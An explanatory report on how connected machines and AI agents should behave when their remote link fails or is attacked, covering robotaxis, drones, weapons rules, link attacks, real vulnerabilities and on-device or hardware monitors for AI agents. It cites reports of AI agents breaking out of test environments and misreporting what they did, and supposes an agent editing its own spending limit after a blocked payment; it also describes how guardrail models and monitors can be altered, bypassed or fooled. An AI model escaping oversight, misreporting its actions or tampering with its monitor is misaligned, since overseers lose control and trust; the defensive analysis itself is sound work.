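The change also works only if staff notice the outage and the message reaches the cars. A power cut can disable mobile masts as well as traffic lights, and a car that never received the message would go back to sending requests. An on-device rule could cover this case. For example, a car that has waited 30 seconds at a dark junction could treat it as a four-way stop and proceed if its own sensors show a clear road.

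Waymo had begun returning cars to its depots at about 3 p.m., before the surge in requests, because some of its own facilities had lost power. One substation fire knocked out the traffic signals, disrupted the depots and generated the extra requests, although engineers who calculate the chance of losing a link often treat such failures as independent. A backup network connection is much less useful if it depends on the same electricity supply as the first.

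According to a letter from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026), the commission's staff asked Waymo for more information, and in May 2026 the company supplied, among other things, its procedures for keeping riders safe during disruptions.

### What written rules require

China has drafted a mandatory national standard on the safety of automated driving systems that addresses the kind of failure the July commentary describes in Wuhan. According to that commentary, drafters finished the standard on 16 June 2026 and prepared it for official approval. It would require the driving system to carry out a reasonable control strategy using what is on board when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, rather than leave the problem to the remote assistants.

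The rule as reported would clearly forbid a car from waiting indefinitely for an answer, as some of Waymo's did. It is less clear whether the rule would have changed anything in Wuhan. If the cars there did lose contact and stop, they did so without waiting for an answer, and a manufacturer could argue that stopping was a reasonable strategy. The rule's effect therefore depends largely on whether the standard defines "reasonable" by where the car stops. Cutting the connection in a tunnel, at a junction and on an elevated road without a shoulder would be a more informative test than cutting it on an empty track.

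Civil drones can also lose their link, but they can't simply stop in flight. The European Union's 2019 product rules, Delegated Regulation 2019/945, require several classes of small drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or, failing that, to end the flight with less danger to people in the air and on the ground. The manufacturer can choose whether the drone returns to its starting point or lands. In the United States, the rules for small commercial drones, Part 107, make the pilot responsible for ensuring that the aircraft won't be an undue hazard if control is lost for any reason.

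Predictability matters when a drone loses its link because other people have to plan around it. An air traffic controller who knows that the drone will climb to a certain height and fly home can keep other aircraft out of its way. If the drone worked out a cleverer route for itself, it might reduce its own risk but put everyone else in more danger.

For weapons, continuing and stopping both carry serious risks, and a link may fail when an operator wants to call off an attack. The US Department of Defense addressed part of this problem in the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. In semi-autonomous weapons, a person selects the targets. The directive required designers to ensure that such weapons, when carried on unmanned vehicles or aircraft, would not select and attack new targets by themselves if communications were degraded or lost.

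Here the weapon continues to operate with fewer permissions. The restriction covers only targets that an authorized operator had not already selected, so the weapon could still attack a target chosen before the link failed. That may be acceptable for a fixed radar station a minute later, but it is much harder to defend for a truck that has since parked beside a school, because the operator can no longer cancel the attack.

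The Department replaced that version in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two and found that the new text still lists degraded communications among the possible causes of failure. The new text also defines an autonomous weapon almost exactly as before, as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator.

By that definition, an autonomous weapon doesn't need a link to choose a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and that people expect them to be useful where communications are degraded or denied. A semi-autonomous weapon can't choose new targets after losing its link, which is a reason to build autonomous ones. Whether an autonomous weapon should behave differently after losing contact depends on limits its operators set before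 launch, such as an area it may not leave or a time after which it must stop attacking.

These rules may change soon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 requiring the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending and argued that it should clarify the definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. A weapon's category determines whether it may pick its next target after losing its link.

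## What an attacker can do through the link

An accident can only stop messages from getting through, but an attacker with access to the link can also read messages, forge them, resend old ones, or delay them until they are no longer useful. In the bank-transfer example, the phone sends reports to a remote monitor and receives stop commands and permissions to pay. Suppose an attacker controls the Wi-Fi router that carries these messages.

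### Five abuses and their protections

| Abuse | Effect on reports | Effect on stop commands | Effect on permissions | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Exposes screens, camera images and locations | Shows when the operator steps in | Shows what the device may do, and until when | Encryption |
| Forging | A false screen hides the wrong recipient | A working device stops | The device does something nobody approved | Signatures |
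| Replaying | An old, normal report covers up a new problem | Last week's stop halts the device today | One approval pays twice | Nonces and counters |
| Delaying | The monitor judges a scene that has changed | The stop arrives after the payment | An approval takes effect after the operator has withdrawn it | Time limits |
| Blocking | The monitor receives nothing | The stop never arrives | The device cannot renew its permission | A second path |

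Encryption makes a message unreadable without the right key, but it doesn't hide the message's timing and usually reveals its approximate size. If the phone sends a screenshot to the monitor before every payment, the attacker can tell, without decrypting anything, when the user is paying somebody. Sending messages of equal size at regular intervals would hide this, but it would use more data and battery.

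The signatures used for chip licences can also protect these messages. If the attacker changes the account number in an approval, the signature check fails and the phone rejects the approval. Stop commands need signatures too, because a false stop can be dangerous. The security firm IOActive (2026) describes how someone 70 metres away can switch off a window-cleaning robot's suction while it is working.

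An attacker can replay a signed message, because the copy carries a genuine signature. Counters and nonces let the phone reject such copies, just as they let a chip reject an old licence. Counters also reveal gaps. If the monitor receives report 41 and then report 43, report 42 is missing or late. But if the attacker drops everything after 41, no gap appears, and the monitor can detect the attack only from the missing heartbeats.

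A delayed message can pass both checks, since it is genuine and the phone has never accepted it before. Suppose the monitor approves a payment at 10:00, and the attacker holds the approval back. At 10:05 the operator learns that the account belongs to a fraudster and sends a cancellation, which the attacker drops. At 10:10 the attacker releases the approval, and the payment goes through. A time limit of 30 seconds would have prevented this. The phone doesn't need an accurate clock to enforce the limit, because it can start a timer when it sends the request and reject any answer that takes too long.

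A device shouldn't discard a stop command merely because it is old, since stopping late is usually better than not stopping at all. But an attacker could save a stop command and send it when a car is on an elevated road. A car that receives an old stop command could therefore head for a safe place to park instead of braking where it is.

Even very short delays matter if the link is part of the machine's control loop. In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, a survey of attacks on remotely operated four-legged robots, Sabouri (2026) warns that a delay of 50 milliseconds can make such a robot miss a step on a staircase and fall. But Sabouri also gives 50 to 200 milliseconds as an acceptable delay for a handheld controller. The two figures are easiest to reconcile if the robot keeps its own balance and receives only general directions from the operator, which is also a good defence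 against deliberate delays. Direct evidence is thin, since only 15 of the survey's roughly 130 sources are peer-reviewed work with tests on four-legged robots.

### Why cryptography cannot guarantee delivery

These cryptographic protections keep messages secret and genuine, but they can't ensure that messages arrive. An attacker needs no key to drown out the signal with a radio jammer, cut a cable or flood the monitor's server with traffic. An attacker can also use the signature check to block a command, because changing one character of a stop command makes the phone reject it and carry on.

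The operator can ask the device to confirm each stop, but the attacker can block the confirmation as well. When no confirmation arrives, the operator can't tell whether the device missed the command or obeyed it but its reply was lost. Confirming the confirmation only moves the uncertainty to the last message. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, and have proved that no fixed number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain they agree.

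The operator resends the stop command under the same number until a confirmation arrives, and the device carries it out only once. Without that confirmation, the operator has to assume that the device is still running. An expiring permission limits how long the device can keep running.

### The dilemma of deliberate blocking

An attacker who can jam the link can stop a fail-closed device or let a fail-open device run unmonitored. For accidental disconnections, a designer can choose the policy that does less harm on average. That average is misleading for attacks, because an attacker can jam the link when the policy does the most harm.

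Suppose each outage affects one payment. In this invented example, a late payment costs the user 2 euros, a payment to a stranger costs 500 euros, and an unmonitored assistant picks the wrong recipient once in 1,000 payments. In an accidental outage, failing closed costs 2 euros and failing open costs an average of 50 cents.

Now suppose the attacker first plants an instruction on the screen that is certain to redirect the payment, and then blocks the monitor. Failing open costs 500 euros, and failing closed still costs 2. If *a* is the share of outages that are deliberate, failing open is cheaper only as long as:

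500*a* + 0.5(1 − *a*) < 2

Failing open is better only while *a*, the share of outages caused by attacks, is below about 0.3 percent, or three in every 1,000.

An attacker may want a robotaxi to stop. The Wuhan stoppage, whatever its cause, shows how much disruption 100 stationary cars can create, and someone could get the same result by jamming a fleet of fail-closed cars, without defeating any safeguard. The right policy for a lost connection therefore depends partly on who is likely to attack. Failing closed works against a thief who wants a phone to keep making payments, but it helps an extortionist who wants to halt taxis.

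Reducing the device's permissions during an outage makes both attacks less rewarding. Suppose an offline phone may pay up to 20 euros, and only to accounts the user has paid before. A thief gains almost nothing by jamming the monitor. A saboteur can still prevent larger payments, but the user can pay for lunch. The limit should apply per day rather than per outage, because otherwise an attacker could switch the jammer on and off to get a new 20-euro allowance each time.

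Meyer and Larmanjat (2026), in *Disconnected but resilient*, recommend something similar for AI agents in vehicles, drones and factories. When the connection fails, the agent switches from a large model in the cloud to a smaller one on the device, while fixed safety rules between the model and its tools prevent dangerous actions. They also want operators to be able to halt a rogue agent that is disconnected. Their advice is aimed at lost connections in general. An attacker who can block the connection deliberately can force the switch to the smaller model, which may be easier to deceive, so the fixed rules matter more than in an accidental outage.

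A second link helps if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Suppose each of two links is down 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. If a shared cause accounts for a fifth of each link's downtime, both are down together for about 18 hours a year. An attacker looks for a shared cause. One jammer can cover several mobile networks, so a second SIM card adds little protection. A satellite link may force the attacker to use different equipment, but if both links end at the same server, flooding that server disables both. Each extra link also gives forged messages another way in, so it needs the same checks as the first.

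Jamming of drones' radio links became so common in the war in Ukraine that from 2024 both sides flew growing numbers of drones that unspool a thin optical fibre behind them. Radio jamming doesn't affect the signal in the fibre, so the pilot keeps the video picture and can still call off an attack. But the fibre adds weight, limits the drone's range to the length of the spool, and can snag or break.

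Another approach is to make the drone depend less on its link. Some drones let the pilot mark a target and then steer themselves over the last stretch, where jamming near the target would otherwise cut off control. Such a drone is fail-open in its final approach, so jamming no longer protects the target, but it can still prevent the pilot from cancelling the attack if a civilian walks into view. Fibre preserves the pilot's control but reduces the drone's range and reliability.

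### Links that manufacturers left unprotected

Defences against reading and forging messages are much more mature than defences against blocking them. Sabouri rates defences for the communication link at 7 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, meaning organisations already use them in the field. Several manufacturers have nevertheless sold connected machines without adequate checks.

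In the best-known case, in 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took control of parts of a Jeep Cherokee. CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) relays press reports that they could disable the transmission and, at lower speeds, stop the engine or disable the brakes. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse.

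The manufacturer, FCA US (2015), told the US road safety regulator that a communications port in the car's radio had accepted commands from unauthenticated sources. A security test found the weakness in January 2014. New cars had improved software from July 2014, but the company didn't release an update for all the affected cars already on the road until July 2015.

The mobile carrier, Sprint, closed remote access to the port across its network on 23 July 2015, two days after a magazine published the story, and owners didn't have to do anything. Repairing the cars took far longer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 537,305 of about 1.4 million vehicles, or 38 percent, as remedied in the October 2015 filing, and almost 99 percent in the July 2017 filing.

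The carrier could protect every car at once because the long-range attack had to pass through its network. Its fix didn't cover the car's short-range wireless connection, which stayed vulnerable until 27 July. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) found no confirmed hacking in 30 complaints and field reports, 26 of which arrived after the magazine article. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, advised manufacturers to isolate safety-critical systems from remote communications, so that an intruder who takes over the radio can't reach the brakes.

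More recent research has found similar weaknesses in robots. Yarbo, which makes yard robots, put the same login details for its message server into every copy of its phone app. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warns in *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026) that these details gave access to live data from every Yarbo robot. An outsider could also use them to send commands to any robot whose serial number they knew, and the live data included the serial numbers.

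Giving each customer a separate login would not have solved the problem, because Yarbo's server checked that a user had a valid login but not which robots that user was allowed to reach. One stolen login could still give access to the whole fleet, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-7368 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. Yarbo released a corrected app and said that a May 2026 server update would enforce the missing check. CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws.

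The software engineer Sammy Azdoufal found a similar problem by accident. While trying to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller, he gained access to thousands of other people's machines (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). DJI's portable battery stations, which used the same infrastructure, also appeared, according to DroneXL (2026). DJI fixed the main problem with two automatic patches on 8 and 10 February, but at least one other vulnerability was still open on 17 February.

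The Unitree Go1, a robot dog, had an undocumented remote-access service that started automatically. *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), from AHA!, a group that coordinates security disclosures, warns that the manufacturer or anyone else with a valid access key could use the service to take complete control of the robot and reach the network it was connected to. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) adds that anyone who found the service's public web interface could, without logging in, locate the robots and watch live video from those online. Unitree cancelled the known key within days of the March 2025 disclosure, but it could still issue another, so AHA! advises owners to disable the service.

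Unitree's G1, a humanoid robot, sends sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator, according to Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*. Encryption would not protect the operator's privacy, because the recipient is the one collecting the data. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nonetheless call the G1's security architecture the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot.

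An attacker can sometimes reach many machines without a central server. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of four Unitree models, including the G1. An infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and take them over without any action by a person. Disconnecting the robots from the internet would not stop the infection from spreading through a warehouse.

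### When the attacker controls the remote side

An attacker on a well-protected link can only delay or block messages unless they break the encryption or signatures. An attacker who steals the operator's signing key can send commands that every device will accept as genuine. A hijacked management server can reach the whole fleet at once, whereas a jammer affects only the devices near it.

This happened to the office equipment of Stryker, a US medical technology company, in March 2026. Stryker managed its employees' phones and computers through Microsoft Intune, a cloud service that can erase devices remotely. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* cites an unnamed source who said attackers took over an Intune administrator's account and used it to create another with full powers. They then erased almost 80,000 devices within hours, though they claimed more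 than 200,000. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that Check Point Research, a security group, attributed the attack to Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran.

The attackers apparently needed no malicious software, because erasing devices is an ordinary Intune function. The Record's *Stryker tells SEC that timeline for recovery from cyberattack unknown* reports that Stryker ruled out malware and ransomware in its filing with the US financial regulator. Stronger encryption on the link would not have helped, because the command came from the legitimate server. Stryker said that its medical products were unaffected because the attack was confined to its internal Microsoft systems. If the same server had managed its products, the attackers might have reached those too.

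A remote stop for AI systems carries the same risk. A rule that lets emergency officials clear robotaxis from an area within two minutes is useful during a fire, but someone who hijacked the channel for sending those orders could clear robotaxis from a whole city.

### Approval by several key holders

After the attack, CISA (2026) advised organisations to give each administrator only the permissions needed for daily work. It also advised them to require a second administrator's approval for sensitive actions such as erasing devices, and for changes to administrators' roles or the system's settings. Requiring approval for role changes is essential because otherwise an intruder with one administrator account could create a second and use it to approve requests made from the first.

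Signing keys can work in the same way. In a "2 of 3" arrangement, three people hold separate keys, and a device carries out a command only if at least two of them have signed it. The table is based on invented figures, with a 2 percent chance that an attacker steals any given key in a year and a 90 percent chance that any given holder can be reached in an emergency. All these events are assumed to be independent.

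| Signatures required | Chance per year that an attacker gets enough keys | Chance that too few holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.04% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.9% |

Requiring two keyholders to act together makes theft much harder but almost doubles the chance that nobody can issue a command in time. Adding a spare holder, so that any 2 of 3 can issue a command, reduces both risks below those of a single key, and 3 of 5 is better still. These gains shrink if the holders share a weakness. If all five keep their keys in the same company's password manager, an attacker may need to break into only one system.

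If a server counts the approvals and then signs the command with a single key, an attacker who steals that key can skip the count. The device should check each approver's signature itself. Another option is a threshold signature, in which the approvers compute one signature together and no machine ever contains the whole key.

Collecting signatures takes time, which is acceptable for a weekly chip licence but not for a car that is about to drive into a flooded tunnel. The number of signatures required could depend on how much damage a false command would do. One person could stop a single car, while stopping a whole fleet, or sending it back onto the road after a safety halt, could require three. If renewing a permission takes two of three keys, an attacker who destroys two of them prevents every renewal.

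### Limits on what a remote command can do

A stolen key is less useful if the device rejects dangerous commands from any sender. With the hard-coded check that Rüb and Gerhards propose, a boiler would reject a command to overheat, even from the manufacturer's own server. Limiting what remote staff can do has a similar effect in robotaxis. An intruder who took over a Waymo assistant's account could give the car bad advice but not drive it, whereas a Tesla account could let the intruder drive the car at low speed.

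Devices can also limit how quickly a command takes effect across a fleet. Suppose each of 80,000 phones waits a random time of up to 24 hours before carrying out a command to erase itself, and staff notice and cancel the command after three hours. The attackers would erase about 10,000 phones instead of all of them. The delay would be a nuisance when someone really has stolen a phone, but the phone could lock immediately and erase its data later, since the owner can undo a lock. Staff must be able to cancel the command through a route that the attackers don't control.

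A software update is the hardest command to limit, because it can replace the limits. A manufacturer can require several signatures for an update and send it to a small group of devices first, so that staff may spot a malicious or faulty version before it reaches the rest. But when the update is an urgent repair, a slow rollout leaves devices exposed for longer. Blocking the attack on the network, as Sprint did for the Jeep, can shorten that exposure, but only if the attack has to cross a network that someone trustworthy controls.

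## What someone who controls the device can do to its monitor

Encryption and signatures protect a message only until it reaches the device. If somebody else controls the device, its enforcement point may no longer act on a genuine stop command. An on-device policy is even more exposed, because the device stores the rules, decides whether they have been broken, and enforces that decision.

### Three parties who can reach the monitor

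The device's owner, malicious software and the monitored system may all be able to interfere with an on-device monitor. Suppose a phone assistant makes bank transfers, and the phone has a spending limit, a guardrail model, a log of the assistant's actions, and a clock that determines when a permission expires. The table gives examples of what each party could do.

| Part of the monitor | Owner | Malicious software | Monitored system in the same trust domain |
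|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Raises a limit that somebody else set | Approves a thief's account | Removes a rule that blocks its task |
| Guardrail model | Replaces it with one that allows everything | Alters it to miss one kind of fraud | Closes it or withholds information from it |
| Logs | Deletes evidence before a dispute | Hides the theft | Leaves out or misreports its own actions |
| Clock | Keeps an expired permission in use | Makes old rules look current | Gives itself more time for its task |

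Someone who controls a device has physical access to it and as much time as they like to tamper with its monitor. They have little reason to disable a monitor that protects their own money, apart from annoyance at false alarms. They have a much stronger motive when the monitor protects somebody else, for example when an employer restricts a company phone or a government restricts what a data centre may compute.

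Malicious software usually runs on a device that doesn't belong to its author, and what it can access depends on how much of the device it controls. An ordinary malicious app may be unable to access another app's files, while software that controls the operating system can probably change everything in the table. The author also has a reason to make the monitor appear to be running, since the user may notice if it disappears.

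The monitored system can interfere with its monitor without any outside attacker. NVIDIA (2026), in an introduction to its Open Agent Safety Platform, cites recent reports from several AI companies of agents that broke out of test environments. Some of these agents also misreported what they had done. NVIDIA attributes the breakouts to a combination of tools, time and ambiguous instructions, not to a single new capability. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), the company also thinks agents can stray from their tasks after running into a blocked action, a bug or a missing tool. A monitor that blocks actions may therefore prompt an agent to interfere with it. For example, if an agent can edit the file that contains its spending limit, it may do so after a payment is blocked.

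### AI models on other people's phones

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys security research on AI models that run on phones. It starts from the fact that a developer who ships a model to users' phones no longer controls the model or its runtime, the software that loads and runs it.

The survey considers attackers who control a model's input, its stored file or its running process. Attacks on the file are often the most practical, because anyone can install the app on their own phone and study it there. Attacks on the running process are also practical on the attacker's own phone, but much harder on somebody else's. Huang and colleagues consider attacks through the input less practical, because users normally control what goes into a model on their phone.

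That last judgement fits the image classifiers that most of this research covers, but it applies poorly to a guardrail model, which reads whatever is on the screen, including text that strangers wrote. Huang and colleagues recognise this problem for phone agents, where a malicious prompt or a misleading sensor reading can trigger an unauthorized action without any change to the model.

Someone who alters a model may be able to hide the change. The survey describes an attack that changes selected weights so that the model gives wrong answers in chosen cases but still works well on ordinary inputs. A guardrail model altered this way could pass routine tests and still let through the one kind of payment the attacker cares about.

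A copy of the model helps even an attacker who can't alter the one on the victim's phone. In one study that the survey covers, researchers fooled the models in 38 of 53 Android apps whose developers had adapted existing models. They did it by working out which public model each developer had started from. MobileGrail, the phone-sized guardrail model, is also based on an open model. With a local copy, an attacker can practise in private and then use only the wording that works, whereas practising against a remote monitor means sending attempts to its operator, who may notice them.

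Huang and colleagues caution that access to a model doesn't guarantee a working attack. The attacker may have to get past custom encryption, find the few weights that matter among millions, or get a prepared input onto the victim's phone.

Developers can make tampering harder. One method, DynaMO, disguises the model's structure and weights. It cut the share of weights that an extraction tool could recover from 98.76 to 52.52 percent, but used 28.1 percent more memory. Another, MMGuard, ties a model to its app and prevents an altered copy from running. It worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to the model's start-up. But the check runs on the phone as part of the app, so someone who can alter the app may be able to bypass it.

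A trusted execution environment gives stronger protection. The hardware isolates this part of the device from the main operating system, so malware in the operating system can't read or change what runs inside it. TZ-LLM, a system for running language models in such an environment, took 5.2 to 28.3 percent longer to produce the first word and 1.3 to 4.9 percent longer to write the rest. If the same percentages applied to the fastest phone version of MobileGrail, a judgement would take 4.9 to 5.5 seconds instead of 4.7. That delay is tolerable, but Huang and colleagues find that phones still lack a widely adopted way to run models in these environments across different chips and AI software.

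Most of the isolation research in the survey aims to prevent model theft. A monitor also needs the rest of the phone to act on its output. Suppose a guardrail model in a protected environment outputs "block", but malware has altered the payment app to ignore it. The payment goes through even though nobody has tampered with the model. One solution is to keep the key that authorizes payments in the protected environment too, and use it only after the guardrail model has allowed the payment.

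### A separate processor in the same machine

A data-centre computer can have a second processor dedicated to network traffic, storage and security, such as NVIDIA's BlueField. In a post on its security software, NVIDIA argues that an intruder who takes over the computer can disable the security programs running on it, but not those running on the BlueField, which is a separate trust domain.

*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) explains how the company uses the latest version of this processor, the BlueField-4, to monitor AI agents. The agent runs in a software sandbox called OpenShell on the computer's main processor. The AI model it relies on runs elsewhere, and the only path between them goes through the BlueField-4. Sentry, the monitoring software on the BlueField-4, has two main parts.

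The first part, DOCA Tower, is a gateway for the agent's traffic. It decrypts each request and checks it against the operator's rules before passing it on. Specialised AI models can also classify the traffic, either while the gateway holds a request or in parallel, and look for changes in the agent's behaviour.

The other part, DOCA Argus, reads selected pieces of the main computer's memory directly, without installing anything on that computer. It identifies the running programs and compares their hashes with a list of expected ones. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. Argus also looks for signs of trouble, such as an unexpected program or library.

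If the agent breaks a rule, Sentry can cut it off, within milliseconds according to NVIDIA. The BlueField-4 keeps the records, which NVIDIA describes as tamper-evident, meaning an investigator could detect a later change.

The best feature of this design is probably that the monitor sits on the path between the agent and its model. The monitor doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own behaviour, and an agent cut off from its model can't plan another step. But cutting the path may not stop an ordinary program that the agent has already started on the main computer. An agent whose model runs on the same processor also has no such path to cut.

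Argus's findings are less certain. NVIDIA calls the computer's memory the "authoritative source of truth" about what the system is doing. An intruder who controls the operating system can't reach the processor that reads the memory, but can change the memory's contents. The gateway's traffic monitoring doesn't have this weakness.

NVIDIA also claims that attackers cannot tamper with or bypass the rules that BlueField enforces, which is a strong claim about its own product. *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, an article on the German hardware news site Hardwareluxx, leaves open whether Sentry can reliably detect everything an agent shouldn't do. Detection depends on how the operator writes the rules and on whether the monitor recognises bad behaviour. Hardwareluxx also notes that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them. A second NVIDIA processor gives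 little independent assurance to a buyer who doubts the company's engineering or motives.

Sentry is a product, though a new one. NVIDIA already had instructions in 2025 for installing Argus on the older BlueField-3, in *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service*. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports that NVIDIA said in October that the full design, which combines OpenShell and Sentry, is available. OpenShell is open-source and runs on other makers' processors, but Sentry needs supported NVIDIA hardware. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* describes Sentry as optional, so an agent running in OpenShell may not have a hardware monitor.

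This arrangement protects the operator of a data centre from its agents and from malware, but it does not protect anyone else from the operator, who writes the rules and can change them.

### A monitor sealed in with the chip

In 2025, Petrie and colleagues proposed the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which also protects against the owner. It seals each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through this processor, which can record what the chip computes, sign claims about it, and block work that breaks the rules. For example, it could certify that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or the model.

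If its sensors detect tampering, the enclosure erases its secret keys, including the private key that signs the claims. An owner who broke in might still have a working AI chip, but couldn't use it to produce claims that anyone would believe. The enclosure could also disable the chip permanently by blowing a large number of tiny fuses.

Petrie and colleagues want the sensors and the erasure mechanism to be completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely. Otherwise, someone who found a flaw in the processor's software could destroy a rival's data centre over the network. An earthquake or a careless repair might still set off a false alarm and destroy working chips, which would be expensive.

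*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the proposal, calls for the guarantee processor itself to resist physical attacks that get through the enclosure, and to have a reliable clock if any rules depend on time. It suggests placing the processor close to fragile parts such as the tamper sensors, so that an attacker would struggle to reach one without disturbing the other.

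Ansari compares this design with Petrie's proposal to spread thousands of small licence checks across the chip. Those checks provide redundancy, but they are exposed, with no single barrier around them. The enclosure provides that barrier but relies on one processor for enforcement, so an attacker who gets in and defeats that processor defeats the whole system.

The sealed design is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions might rely on locks, seals, simple sensors and security cameras, with a modified network card doing the guarantee processor's job for a whole server. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes tamper resistance against states as an active research area. It adds that FIPS 140-3, a US standard for hardware that protects cryptographic keys, was not written explicitly with state attackers in mind. Weaker versions of some parts already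 exist. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds that current hardware can protect a model's weights, although most trusted execution environments still work only on ordinary processors, not AI chips.

### How a device proves what it is running

An unaltered monitor is useful to an outsider only if the outsider can confirm that it is there. Remote attestation provides evidence that it is. For example, a bank could require evidence that a phone is running an approved monitor before accepting payments from the phone's assistant.

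1. When the phone starts, code that the manufacturer has fixed in the hardware computes a hash of the operating system before running it. The operating system then computes hashes of the monitor, its guardrail model and its rules. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
2. The bank sends the phone a nonce.
3. A protected part of the phone's processor signs the measurements together with the nonce, using a private device key that never leaves it.
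4. The bank checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has certified. It also checks that the nonce is the one it has just sent, because otherwise the phone could reuse a report from before somebody altered the monitor.
5. The bank compares the measurements with its list of approved versions. If they match, it accepts the payment.

The report covers only what the phone measured. If the file containing the rules isn't measured, an owner can raise the spending limit and the report will still match. Measurements from start-up also don't reveal later changes to a running program. Argus addresses this by repeating its checks while programs run.

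Checking devices against the approved list can also exclude harmless ones. If an owner installs a different operating system, perhaps because the manufacturer has stopped supporting the phone, the phone will fail the check even if the new system is more secure than the old one.

Even a perfect report proves only which software is running, not that its judgements are good. An untouched copy of MobileGrail would pass attestation and still miss about a fifth of violations. Attestation of a spending limit is more informative, because the bank can read the rule and know what it does. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar limitation for AI chips. A guarantee processor may be able to establish that a model is looking for flaws in a computer system, but not whether the user intends to repair or exploit them.

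Attestation also needs a link, because the nonce has to reach the device and the signed reply has to come back. An outsider therefore learns nothing new during an outage. If the phone proves its condition at 10:00 and goes offline until 14:00, the bank's evidence is four hours old by the time the phone reconnects. The phone could sign a record of its actions while offline and send it afterward, which would help an investigation but couldn't stop a payment that had already gone through. A second processor in the same machine can keep checking during the outage, but its reports can't reach anyone elsewhere until the link returns.

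An owner controls the device, so they can refuse to send a report, just as they can block a stop command. The bank can respond by refusing the payment, because it controls something the owner wants. An outsider who controls nothing the owner wants can only note that the report is missing.

### Rules that are out of date

A device that has been offline for 90 days enforces rules that are at least 90 days old, even if nobody has tampered with it. Its guardrail model may not detect a type of fraud that appeared last month. The device may also accept a command signed with a key that was stolen while it was offline, because it never received the notice cancelling the key. Publishing a security fix can increase the danger, because attackers can study the fix to learn about a flaw the device still has.

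Attestation won't necessarily reveal that the software is old, because the old version is genuine and will pass the check until somebody removes it from the approved list. Signatures don't help much either, because the old version's signature is still valid.

Some rules go out of date much faster than others. A limit of 30 degrees on a heating controller will probably still be sensible in three months, but a list of known fraudsters' accounts may be badly out of date within a week.

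Petrie and colleagues propose that guarantee processors install new firmware regularly, for example every three months, and block the AI chip from operating if they don't. An operating chip would then never run under rules more than about three months old, as long as its owner can't set back the clock. The authority could shorten the interval in a crisis, but an offline chip wouldn't receive that instruction and would keep to the old interval.

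Suppose the devices in a fleet must each update every 90 days, on dates spread evenly over that period, and none updates early. When the manufacturer releases an urgent fix, the devices will run without it for 45 days on average, and the last ones for 90. With weekly updates, the average falls to three and a half days.

Frequent updates have drawbacks. If each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling a device until an engineer repairs it (an invented figure), the fleet will have about 12 such failures a year with quarterly updates and about 156 with weekly ones. A device that goes two weeks without a connection would also stop if it had to update weekly, but not if it had to update quarterly. If the manufacturer goes out of business, every device stops once its last interval runs out.

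Those failures are also unlikely to be independent, because every device receives the same update. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update was a file of detection rules, which companies send out often so that their monitors can detect new attacks.

The usual remedy for a bad update is to go back to the previous version. But if a device can return to any old version, an attacker can restore one with a known flaw. Blocking every return would prevent this, but a faulty update could then leave the device useless. A reasonable compromise is to keep the previous version for a few days and block it permanently once the new one is known to work.

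Designers can also avoid an abrupt stop by reducing a device's permissions as its rules get older. A phone assistant might make normal payments for a week after its last update, then pay only accounts the user has paid before, and make no payments after 90 days. A car should check the age of its rules before a trip begins. If a robotaxi stays in its depot because its rules are too old, its owner loses some fares, but if it reaches the 90-day limit on an elevated road, it still has to get its passengers to a safe place.

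## Who should hold the power to stop AI chips remotely

Encryption and tamper-resistant hardware can make a chip accept commands from only one remote authority, but they don't determine who that authority should be. People disagree sharply about this for AI chips because a company in one country may own the chips while another country's government wants to control them.

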